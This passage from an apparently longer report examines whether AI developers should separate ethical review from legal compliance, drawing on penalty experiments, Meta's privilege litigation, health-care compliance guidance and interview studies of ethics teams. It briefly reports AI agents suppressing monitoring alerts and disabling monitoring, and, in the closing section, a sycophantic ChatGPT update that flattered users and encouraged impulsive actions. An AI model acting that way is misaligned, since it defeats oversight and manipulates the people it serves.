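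The town, Asnières-sur-Seine, had designed its fines differently. They increased with the length of the delay and the family's income, up to 10 euros for each quarter of an hour. Parents had helped design the scheme over a year. The town stressed in its letters and notices that staff had families to get home to, and it warned that it could exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. Deschamps and Pénin think these features explain the difference from Haifa, which is plausible, but the town introduced them all at the same time and there was no control group. Record-keeping also improved between the two years, which would have made the fall look smaller than it was and might explain some of the rises.

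Researchers have also asked online participants to imagine facing the day-care fine, or a similar fine for under-reporting income. In both cases people said they would break the rule less often if they faced a fine and would return to their earlier behaviour when it ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines displaced social motives. A survey is a weak test of this effect, because a parent who imagines a fine may expect to be more punctual than she would really be at the end of a long working day, but it is a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

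Economists call the effect motivation crowding-out, meaning that an outside incentive displaces an inner one. Deschamps and Pénin describe other examples, including Swiss citizens who were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered money for it. But across laboratory cooperation games, punishment increases cooperation on average. Crowding-out therefore occurs only in some cases, and is most likely when the penalty is small and people were already behaving well for other reasons.

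Staff who review frontier models fit the second condition. Many probably took the job because they worry about the technology, so they have more motivation to lose than a random sample of managers.

### Precise rules and broad principles

The wording of a rule may matter as well as the penalty. Accountants have argued about this for decades. Under a precise standard, a company might have to record a lease as debt if it lasts for at least 75 per cent of the equipment's useful life. A company that wants to hide debt can then sign a lease for 74 per cent. Under a broader standard, which covers leases lasting for the "major part" of the equipment's life, the company can't be sure that a 74 per cent lease would be exempt.

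In 2011 Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis published experiments in which experienced chief financial officers had to classify a lease. Those applying a less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment that made the company's accounts look better. One likely reason is that an executive can use a precise threshold to justify her decision. Without one, she has to imagine defending it to an auditor or a court that might disagree.

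Vague wording did not have this effect on employers under civil rights law, and many judges accepted those employers' policies without examining them. Chief financial officers, by contrast, can expect an auditor to question how they interpret an accounting standard.

Principles without enforcement may do very little. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional society. This had no observable effect on their decisions. The experiment tested a single reminder, so it cannot show what years of professional training would do. But it suggests that AI developers may not protect ethical judgment just by giving their engineers a statement of values.

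### What employees report

Surveys of employees reflect working life more realistically than experiments do, but they are much worse at showing cause and effect. In 1999 Treviño, Weaver and colleagues published a survey that asked employees at six large American companies whether they thought their company's ethics programme existed to promote shared values, to detect and punish violations, or to protect senior managers from blame. The first two purposes resemble the integrity and compliance strategies that Lynn Paine had distinguished earlier.

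Employees who saw the programme as based on values gave the best reports on matters such as misconduct at work and their willingness to raise problems. Those who saw it as based on compliance also gave better reports than average, but the link was weaker. Results were clearly worse where employees thought the programme existed to protect senior managers.

Weaver and Treviño surveyed employees at a large financial services company. Employees' belief that the ethics programme was about values was associated with all seven outcomes studied, while the belief that it was about compliance was associated with four. Willingness to report misconduct depended on the combination of the two beliefs. That is a reason to keep values and compliance together, since employees may need to believe both that the company cares about a problem and that it will act on a report.

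None of this shows that a values-based programme makes people behave better. The same employees described both the programme and its results, so someone who likes her employer will tend to praise both. Well-run companies may be more likely to talk about values, and other companies may introduce strict compliance programmes in response to a scandal. A stronger study would introduce different programmes at randomly chosen offices and measure misconduct without asking the employees.

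The surveys are more useful as a warning about motives. Staff at an AI developer who see lawyers rewriting safety promises to reduce liability could easily conclude that the whole process exists to protect the executives. Moving ethical judgment to another department would not remove that suspicion if the executives still ignored that department's judgments.

### When law strengthens moral views

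People also learn from the law what their society takes seriously, which legal scholars call the expressive effect of law. In experiments on conservation, when there were formal penalties, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate and disapproved more strongly of others who failed to. Here the penalties supported the norm, the opposite of what the crowding-out theory predicts.

Penalties can also reassure companies that already obey the law. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a survey of 233 American firms about penalties for breaking environmental law. Only 42 per cent could identify the most prominent recent case in their industry, but 89 per cent could identify some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 per cent had taken some action after hearing of such cases. Thornton and colleagues concluded that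 because most firms already complied, news of a penalty mainly reassured them that compliance was not foolish and reminded them to check their own procedures.

That reassurance would be valuable in frontier AI, where developers say competition prevents them from being much more cautious than their rivals. A safety researcher who wants to delay a release has a better argument if the law will also punish a rival for skipping the same test.

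Fines can even lead companies to do more than the law requires. Shimshack and Ward (2008) studied industrial plants in a sector where most already complied with their pollution limits. When regulators fined more violators, many plants that were well below their limits cut their discharges further. This is good evidence that companies don't always stop at the legal minimum, but their motive need not be moral. A plant whose discharges vary from day to day may want a larger safety margin when fines become more likely. Similarly, an AI developer could choose a safety margin for a risk the law requires it to measure without paying more attention to a risk it does not have to measure.

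Staff can take a penalty to mean that the problem matters, but also that their colleagues cannot be trusted. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a review of research on social dilemmas, finds that penalties can make people less trusting of others' motives and so less willing to cooperate. Some of the experiments that Deschamps and Pénin discuss found this effect especially where trust had been high. A new penalty is therefore more likely to strengthen moral views where people were unsure what was expected, or feared that their restraint would leave them worse off than others. It is more likely to weaken those views in a small group whose members already trusted each other to do the right thing.

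Trust is low between competing frontier AI companies, so a law with real penalties could support caution. Inside a safety team, trust may be high, and managers could do harm by treating every judgment as a possible violation. A developer could keep the company's legal duties strict while giving individual reviewers plenty of room for judgment. In *La construction d'une sanction*, the parents' involvement and the town's explanations may have mattered as much as the fines, which suggests that reviewers should also help write the rules they apply.

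### From one person to a review team

These experiments may not apply well to a team that reviews AI models. The parents in Haifa gained time by being late and paid the fine themselves. A reviewer at an AI developer gains less directly from a risky release, although she may own shares in the company, and the company would pay any fine. Sooy's participants were slightly more likely to break the rule when the firm would pay (8.8 per cent) than when the manager would (3.7 per cent), but no less likely to see the choice as ethical.

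The experiments also gave people a known rule and a clear way to break it, whereas advocates of separation worry that reviewers who spend their days on listed risks may stop noticing unlisted ones. A reviewer could treat the work as an ethical matter and still miss a new danger because the compliance report took all week. If the problem is lack of time, more staff would solve it without changing who reports to whom.

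Team members can also correct each other by asking who might get hurt, which brings the others back to the ethical question. This could make a mixed team more resilient than an individual, but hierarchy can cancel the advantage. In one study, managers said they would be more likely to take part in misconduct if a supervisor ordered it. At the Challenger's contractor, the engineers gave the right advice, but the managers thought about the decision differently and overruled them. An ethics team with no power over releases would be in the same position as those engineers.

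A developer could test the main claim fairly cheaply by giving several teams of reviewers the same file on a fictional model, with a few serious dangers hidden in it that no law covers. Half the teams would also complete a compliance report, and the rest would do an equally long task unrelated to the law, so that all the teams had the same time left to look for dangers. If the teams with the compliance report found fewer dangers, that would be much better evidence for separation than findings from day-care centres.

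## How legal exposure affects what staff record and say

A reviewer who notices a danger that no law covers still has to report it, and at a large company she will usually do so in writing. If someone later sues the company, they can demand its internal documents, so her warning may end up in front of a judge. Companies plan for this, and the prospect of a lawsuit can affect which studies staff run and how they word the results.

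### One memo and its readers

Suppose a safety reviewer tests a chatbot on 200 simulated patients, and it talks six of them out of seeing a doctor. She writes to the head of the product team that people will die if the company releases this version. SB 53 does not cover this kind of harm.

An employee whose job is to get a danger fixed wants her memo about it to be blunt and widely read. The compliance officer has to check whether the finding affects any promise or legal duty, then keep the memo as proof that the company looked into it. The company's lawyer has a duty to protect the company, and can imagine how a sentence about people dying would sound in court. He may advise her to reword the memo, send it to fewer people, or address it to him with a request for legal advice.

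A memo that only four people may read is less likely to reach the engineer who could fix the problem, even though no one involved is behaving badly.

The lawyer might also improve the memo. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the two business groups filed in support of Meta, defends this kind of editing. Lawyers routinely flag careless wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. The brief cites an article for corporate lawyers on avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell", which advises staff to label opinions as opinions and avoid legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". In the chatbot example, "it discouraged six of 200 simulated patients from seeing a doctor" is more accurate than "people will die" and gives the engineers more information. But if the lawyer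 also took out the figure, the warning would be lost.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice. Courts accept the loss of evidence because a lawyer who knows the whole story can better talk a client out of breaking the law. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, a 2025 ruling against Meta, quotes an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's work is telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop".

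A company's attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so a researcher has no right to waive it to make public what the lawyers told her. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes the law professor David Levine, who says that calling a conversation privileged does not make it so, because a court looks at the conversation's purpose.

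The reviewer's memo to the product team would probably not qualify. In June 2026, in litigation over teenagers' use of social media, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) cited internal documents in which Meta employees indicated that the company's platforms were addictive, a disputed point in the case.

Written warnings from staff can show what a company knew. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a harm that it should have foreseen, and a dated warning makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The same warning can help the company if somebody acted on it, because a record that staff found and fixed a problem is evidence of care. The most damaging record is a clear warning that nobody answered. A company can avoid having such a record by answering warnings, but also by getting staff to write fewer of them.

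### The allegations against Meta

Former Meta researchers accuse the company of limiting what its researchers could study and report. In 2021 Frances Haugen disclosed to Congress what Meta knew about its products and teenagers' mental health. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that the company responded by taking control of research. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he says researchers on sensitive subjects such as youth safety had to show their plans, data and reports to an assigned member of the legal team at every stage. He alleges that Meta restricted their topics, questions and methods, softened or deleted findings, and had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

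In one of Sattizahn's studies of virtual reality headsets, 44 per cent of users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" for it to know. He also says the company told him to erase evidence that children using its headsets in Germany had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs.

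*Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, summarizes allegations about why Meta's legal staff refused research proposals. The staff reportedly cited the company's effort to avoid "actual knowledge" of children on the platform. Under American children's privacy law, a service for general audiences owes special duties to users under 13 only if it actually knows they are there. A study that found such children could therefore create a legal duty the company would not otherwise have, which may be why the staff refused the proposals.

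Meta rejects this account. Its spokesperson Dani Lever told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the claims rested on "a few examples stitched together" to fit a false narrative, and that since early 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including youth safety. A company determined to know nothing would be unlikely to approve that many studies, but one cannot tell from the number what the lawyers cut from them or which proposals they turned down. Sattizahn is openly hostile to Meta, and his statement is his own account, but five other current and former employees joined the disclosure, and the group gave Congress a large collection of documents.

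### What the courts decided

The courts have examined whether Meta could keep its lawyers' advice to researchers secret. Attorney-client privilege does not apply when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The District of Columbia, which was suing Meta over harm to teenagers, argued that this exception covered four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, and Judge Yvonne Williams agreed in October 2025.

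In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed what Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. Another concerned efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The last dealt with a presentation for executives about harmful content. Judge Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is well short of proof, and Williams wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta said that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental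 Health* (2025).

Two courts in California reviewed the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal ruling. Advice to destroy evidence would have lost its protection, but here the earlier versions still existed. Researchers had discussed changing one study proposal but apparently never did. They had changed a set of slides, but Meta had kept the originals, so the court ordered it to hand over both versions so the plaintiffs could compare them. The plaintiffs had not previously received some of those earlier versions.

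The state court in Los Angeles went further in Meta's favour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote its ruling that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that Meta failed in July to get the Washington ruling set aside. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), the appeal court held only that the judge had made no clear and indisputable error. It therefore did not have to decide whether she was right.

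In August 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, presiding over a federal trial of several states' claims against Meta, took a different view. She refused to bar Sattizahn from testifying about the lawyers, though she doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. Even if a lawyer's message is privileged, she added, a researcher may be able to describe the report as it stood before the lawyer changed it, according to the Daily Journal. Days later Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures in a settlement with 47 states (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). The settlement ended the trial before the jury could weigh Sattizahn's account against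 the company's.

These rulings are good evidence that Meta's lawyers advised on the content of safety research with lawsuits in mind, but much weaker evidence that the advice hid a danger from the people who could have reduced it. The courts protect only evidence that already exists. If a lawyer talks a team out of asking a question, there is no earlier version to compare, and the Los Angeles ruling would keep the conversation secret.

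An AI developer could reduce this problem without keeping its lawyers away from safety work. Lawyers could comment on the wording of a report, while the head of safety research decided which tests to run and which results to include. If the company kept every draft, a later reader could see what had changed. The lawyers could still argue that a finding was wrong or badly worded, but they would have to persuade a researcher to change it.

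### Separating compliance from legal defence

American health care regulators have long worried about lawyers controlling compliance officers. In November 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its voluntary *General Compliance Program Guidance*. Under this guidance, a compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or financial functions, give the organisation legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. The officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board. Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) describes direct reporting as a longstanding OIG position and the new guidance as one of the office's strongest statements on independence.

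A compliance officer needs to be free of other duties that might impair the ability to "identify and raise compliance risks", according to a passage quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights' *OIG Compliance Program Guidance*. A hospital's lawyer who learns of false billing has to think about how to defend the hospital, while a compliance officer should ask how far the problem goes and how to stop it. According to Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance*, the officer should also have authority to see any relevant document and interview anyone connected with the organisation.

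The inspector general can make this advice binding on organisations that get into trouble. The consultancy article *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (2023) points to settlement agreements that bar compliance officers from reporting to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. Other organisations may combine the roles. Hospitals often ask whether their general counsel can also be the compliance officer, and *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* quotes an adviser who finds no clear legal mandate against it.

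Lawyers have reasons to resist moving compliance out of the legal department. Much of compliance is working out what the law means, which is what lawyers are trained to do. The move can also weaken a company's claim to legal privilege. In a 2025 case about pirated content, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to protect entries that a Meta employee had written in a record marked for legal review. He was not a lawyer and was only carrying out a business compliance policy. A company that makes this move should expect opponents in court to read more of what its compliance staff write, so some staff will write less.

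A lawyer who also serves as a compliance officer has to reconcile two sets of duties. Horton's *When Two Worlds Collide* examines the rules of professional conduct that bind lawyers in this position. For example, lawyers must generally keep a client's secrets, but a compliance officer may need to press for disclosure.

Another consultancy article, *Compliance Officers and General Counsel* (2021), says the Justice Department shares the inspector general's view. The department's published questions for prosecutors are less specific. They cover where a company houses its compliance function, with the legal department as one possible answer, and whether compliance staff have enough independence and access to the board. A company could keep compliance under its general counsel and still satisfy prosecutors.

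The inspector general wants to separate compliance from legal defence, which is different from separating it from ethics. *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* reports that the guidance puts new emphasis on patient safety and on integrating it with compliance. An AI developer that followed the health care model would remove its compliance office from the general counsel's control and have it work closely with the safety reviewers. At OpenAI, where the legal function oversees changes to the compliance framework, that would probably mean giving this oversight to someone else.

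### Who may talk to an outside evaluator

Legal exposure also affects what staff tell outsiders. A company that shares privileged legal advice with an outsider generally gives up the privilege, so it has a reason to control what its staff tell outside evaluators. Details of a model's weaknesses could also help an attacker or a competitor. But evaluators who hear only what the company has cleared may miss the problems they are looking for.

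On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

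The dismissed researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

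The researchers may have broken a rule about handling information and also been right that METR needed what they told it. Nobody has published the messages, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive they were. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI's lawyers or fear of a lawsuit caused the dismissals.

The disagreement is over whether the information policy or the safety concern should govern when they conflict. If the policy always governs, whoever interprets it also decides what the evaluator learns. If safety staff may override it whenever they think the danger justifies doing so, the company cannot protect anything a conscientious employee wants to share. OpenAI could appoint a named person outside the legal and research teams to rule on disputed disclosures within a day or two. Staff would then know whom to ask before sending anything, and the board could examine a record of any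 refusal.

### Protection for people who speak

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who manages them or has authority to investigate the problem.

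An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so a researcher who gave METR information her employer wanted to withhold could not rely on these provisions for that disclosure, even if the danger was catastrophic.

The reviewer with the medical chatbot could go to the attorney general, but the deaths she fears are not a catastrophic risk under the statute. California's general whistleblower law is broader, since it covers reports of suspected violations of any state or federal law. It does not help much if the release would be dangerous but lawful. The people with the weakest protection may therefore be those who warn about harms the law does not yet cover, and a separate ethics team would exist to produce those warnings. A company that wants to hear them has to promise protection itself and keep that promise even when a warning is inconvenient.

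### Duties that do not depend on a list

A harm that falls outside SB 53 can still have legal consequences. Negligence law does not list the dangers a company must guard against, and public nuisance law broadly covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the community.

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI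 replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. As Boone describes the complaint, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research from a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A cautious lawyer at another developer could read this and advise against publishing such findings.

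That would be a poor lesson to draw from the complaint, because the state claims that OpenAI's promises of safety were deceptive. A developer could reduce the risk of such a claim by promising less, or by fixing the problems before making the promise. If a company kept the research private, the state could still demand it from the company's files.

If a company's duties begin only when it knows that children use its product, a lawyer can reasonably advise it not to find out. Under a general duty, which holds the company to what a careful company would have foreseen, failing to look may itself be careless. But the person suing still has to prove what a proper study would have found, which is difficult when the only people able to run one worked for the company and never did.

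A specific legal duty to test can make it easier to get risks studied, because failing to do the study is then itself a violation. Under the European Code, for example, a lawyer who advised a signatory against looking for systemic risks would be advising it to break its commitment. A compliance officer who is independent of the lawyers then becomes an ally of the safety reviewer, since both need the test to take place.

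## Who can stop a release when no law requires it

A legal duty can make a company run a test, but someone with authority still has to act on the result. Suppose the reviewer's chatbot study goes ahead, nobody softens her report, and it confirms that the new version talks some patients out of seeing a doctor. No frontier AI law forbids the release, so the company's own decision-making rules determine whether the product team has to act on her findings.

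### Where a reviewer's power comes from

A reviewer has the most power when the product cannot launch without her signature. The consulting firm's ethics board had this power. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on military AI, argues for veto power more generally. It cites nuclear non-proliferation, bioethics and labour rights as fields where making the danger visible was not enough, and preventing a particular use required a veto.

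A veto over a release is hard to use well without a budget. A reviewer without her own engineers has to ask the product team for access to the model and for people's time to fix it. She also needs to be able to reach senior executives, since a product manager who dislikes her decision will probably appeal to them. And there have to be consequences for ignoring her, such as a fine, a smaller bonus or an uncomfortable board meeting.

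Compliance teams usually have more of this power than ethics teams do, mainly because a law or a regulator stands behind them.

| Source of power | Compliance team | Ethics team |
|---|---|---|
| Required sign-off | Common, for example in privacy and security reviews | Only at companies with an established ethics review, and often advisory even there |
| Budget | Easier to justify, because a violation can lead to a fine | Small, and sometimes borrowed from the product team |
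| Access to executives | Regulators often expect it | Depends on finding a sympathetic leader |
| Cost of ignoring it | Fines, lawsuits and investigations | Usually none until there is a public scandal |

These are typical arrangements, and a legal mandate does not guarantee influence, as Waldman found with privacy staff.

OpenAI's decision process is clear but depends heavily on one person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage defining the "leadership" that makes final decisions under the Preparedness Framework as the chief executive or a designee. The same person is responsible for resourcing the framework. The assessors gave OpenAI 75 per cent for its decision process and zero for a management-level risk committee, which they could not find in the document. OpenAI's safety advisers therefore depend for their resources on the executive they may need to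 oppose. A board committee can reverse the decision, but only if it learns of the disagreement.

### What ethics staff told researchers

Most of what outsiders know about the power of ethics teams comes from interviews. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These ethics workers said product teams mostly liked the idea of ethics and offered to help, but became less willing when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the money, the staff and the schedule, and company leaders set the deadlines. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

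The burden of proof also fell on those who objected to a launch. Companies rewarded employees for figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers rarely had figures of their own to counter them. One intern's job was to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, but he did not think he saw any while he was there.

Staff who objected to a release took a personal risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become the person who told teams to cancel a launch. He felt he had no protection, and thought people in his position were often too junior to make such decisions.

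Ali and colleagues also spoke to four people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. One was a director whose products relied heavily on automation. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and argued that a small team could not keep auditing every product. His confidence in going without the team's advice looks misplaced, because academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. But he was right about how much a small team can audit, so a company that wants ethics staff to stop bad launches has to hire more of them or tell them which launches to examine.

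Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, examined whether AI ethics work changes products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US-based companies. Some of the companies had made ethics review a normal step before launch, alongside checks on privacy, accessibility and security. Product teams at one such company expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance.

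Even so, the ethics staff had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures remembered being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In a negotiation over a generative AI product, the scientist's team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting to sell, but it accepted the ethics team's advice on other parts of the system.

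The same scientist approved of product managers making the final decision, because someone has to weigh ethical concerns against the product's cost and its benefits to users. This is a good argument against giving ethics staff an unlimited veto, because a team that hears only about harms may block products that would do more good than harm. But the person making the final decision is often someone the company rewards for launching on time.

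Both studies rely on people describing their own frustrations. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately left out legal and policy staff, who might have described the same disputes differently.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they had no obvious interest in making the industry look bad. But 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so many of them may share the same bias.

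McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. Most worked outside ethics, in jobs such as data analysis, cyber security and marketing, so their accounts are a partial check on what ethics teams report. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without proper thought about its risks, and six described a conflict between fairness and profit. Ten said departments worked in isolation from each other, and compliance teams were often disconnected from operations, so ethics teams are not the only ones who find out about a launch too late.

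Deng and colleagues found some progress, with studies since 2023 describing more specialised jobs and more routine testing than earlier ones. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. But most of the research concerns older systems that make predictions, and the review calls for studies inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Reviewers there may have more sympathetic colleagues but also face stronger pressure to release quickly.

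### When a lawyer says no

The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had three arguments that could persuade a product team: a change would make the product better, it would help in a public crisis, or the law required it. The legal argument worked best. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Because of existing or expected laws, some companies had set up whole teams to document their models or reduce bias in advertising.

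The strongest case for combining compliance review with ethical judgment is that an ethicist within the compliance process, like a privacy officer who can talk about fines, no longer has to prove that caution is profitable. This effect can begin before a law is in force. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write policies, hire staff and set aside money.

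However, the focus on legal requirements made other ethics work harder to do. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if a problem posed no near-term legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Three participants complained that much of their teams' work had shifted to legal compliance, leaving too few people for work such as explaining a model's decisions and giving users more control. One of them felt that the team was now doing right by the company and the regulator but not by the people who would use the products.

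Compared with the penalty experiments, these complaints are more direct evidence that compliance work can displace other ethical work. But they come from only three people and do not show what would have happened without the law. The teams might have spent their time on users' interests, or they might have lost their funding, since several participants worried about layoffs and some had already lost their jobs. A team that works mostly on legal requirements may still be better than no team.

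Laws also influence what employees think is important. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared how practitioners rank ethical concerns. Privacy came first in all four, but the rankings otherwise differed. The reviewers connect privacy's top ranking to the strength of privacy law. Staff at frontier developers could easily rank biological weapons and cyberattacks first for the same reason, and scattered deaths from medical advice much lower.

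A legal requirement does not ensure that anyone does the work well. In finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, studies found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. Reviewers in those organisations had to sign off on the work but lacked the budget for it. In a study by McCormack and colleagues, seven of the 15 participants thought fines and orders to stop an activity were at least somewhat helpful, but five of those seven also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

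Outside auditors have a similar weakness. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. A law that requires an audit but no response to it would let more people see a problem without giving any of them the power to fix it.

The narrowing effect comes from laws that cover only particular harms. A law could instead require a named executive to answer in writing any serious objection from a reviewer, whatever harm it concerns. Deng and colleagues make a similar suggestion. They would have companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, which they think may work better than rigid templates. An executive could still give a bad answer, but the reviewer with the medical chatbot would have some legal backing even though no statute mentions the subject of her objection.

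### Teams that companies closed or moved

A separate ethics team lasts only as long as someone is willing to fund it. In early 2023, as part of a large round of job cuts, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles to products. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. This is what one would expect if companies find rules easier to justify than judgment. Microsoft said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing.

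In early 2024 Google split up its responsible innovation team, which had reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. It moved most of the reviewers into trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse of its services. The move could have weakened the reviews by focusing them on known kinds of abuse, or strengthened them by bringing the reviewers closer to people with enforcement powers.

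OpenAI has dissolved several such teams. In May 2024 it broke up the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that products had taken priority over safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The company dissolved its AGI readiness team later that year and its mission alignment team in early 2026. These reorganisations affected whole teams, unlike the dismissal of three researchers in October 2026.

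Reorganisations probably hurt ethics teams more than compliance teams. The intern who looked for proof of harm had three different bosses in three months, and Ali and colleagues point out that such changes break up the personal relationships ethics workers depend on. A launch that needs the privacy office's signature still needs it after the office gets a new manager, but an ethicist whose influence rests on knowing the right engineer has to start again when that engineer moves.

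Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed knew their position was weak. One said that the teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight". Another had informally taken over, as a volunteer, some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off.

A company may close an ethics team without having stopped caring about ethics. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* distinguishes ethics washing, which means adopting principles mainly to impress outsiders, from a loss of influence inside the company, for example because reviewers can only advise or because deadlines leave them no time. The paper relies on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and it is hard to tell from these how much influence a team had before it closed. Judging whether a closure mattered would require comparing how many launches reviewers changed before and after it.

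The closures show that separating ethical review from legal compliance does little, on its own, to protect it. A company can close a separate ethics team without breaking any law, and the team's independence may make it easy to cut because no product depends on it. That is a reason to put ethical review where a company cannot easily remove it, either in a legally required process or under the board.

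### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Four days later the company began to withdraw it fully. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported on the same events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for the *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

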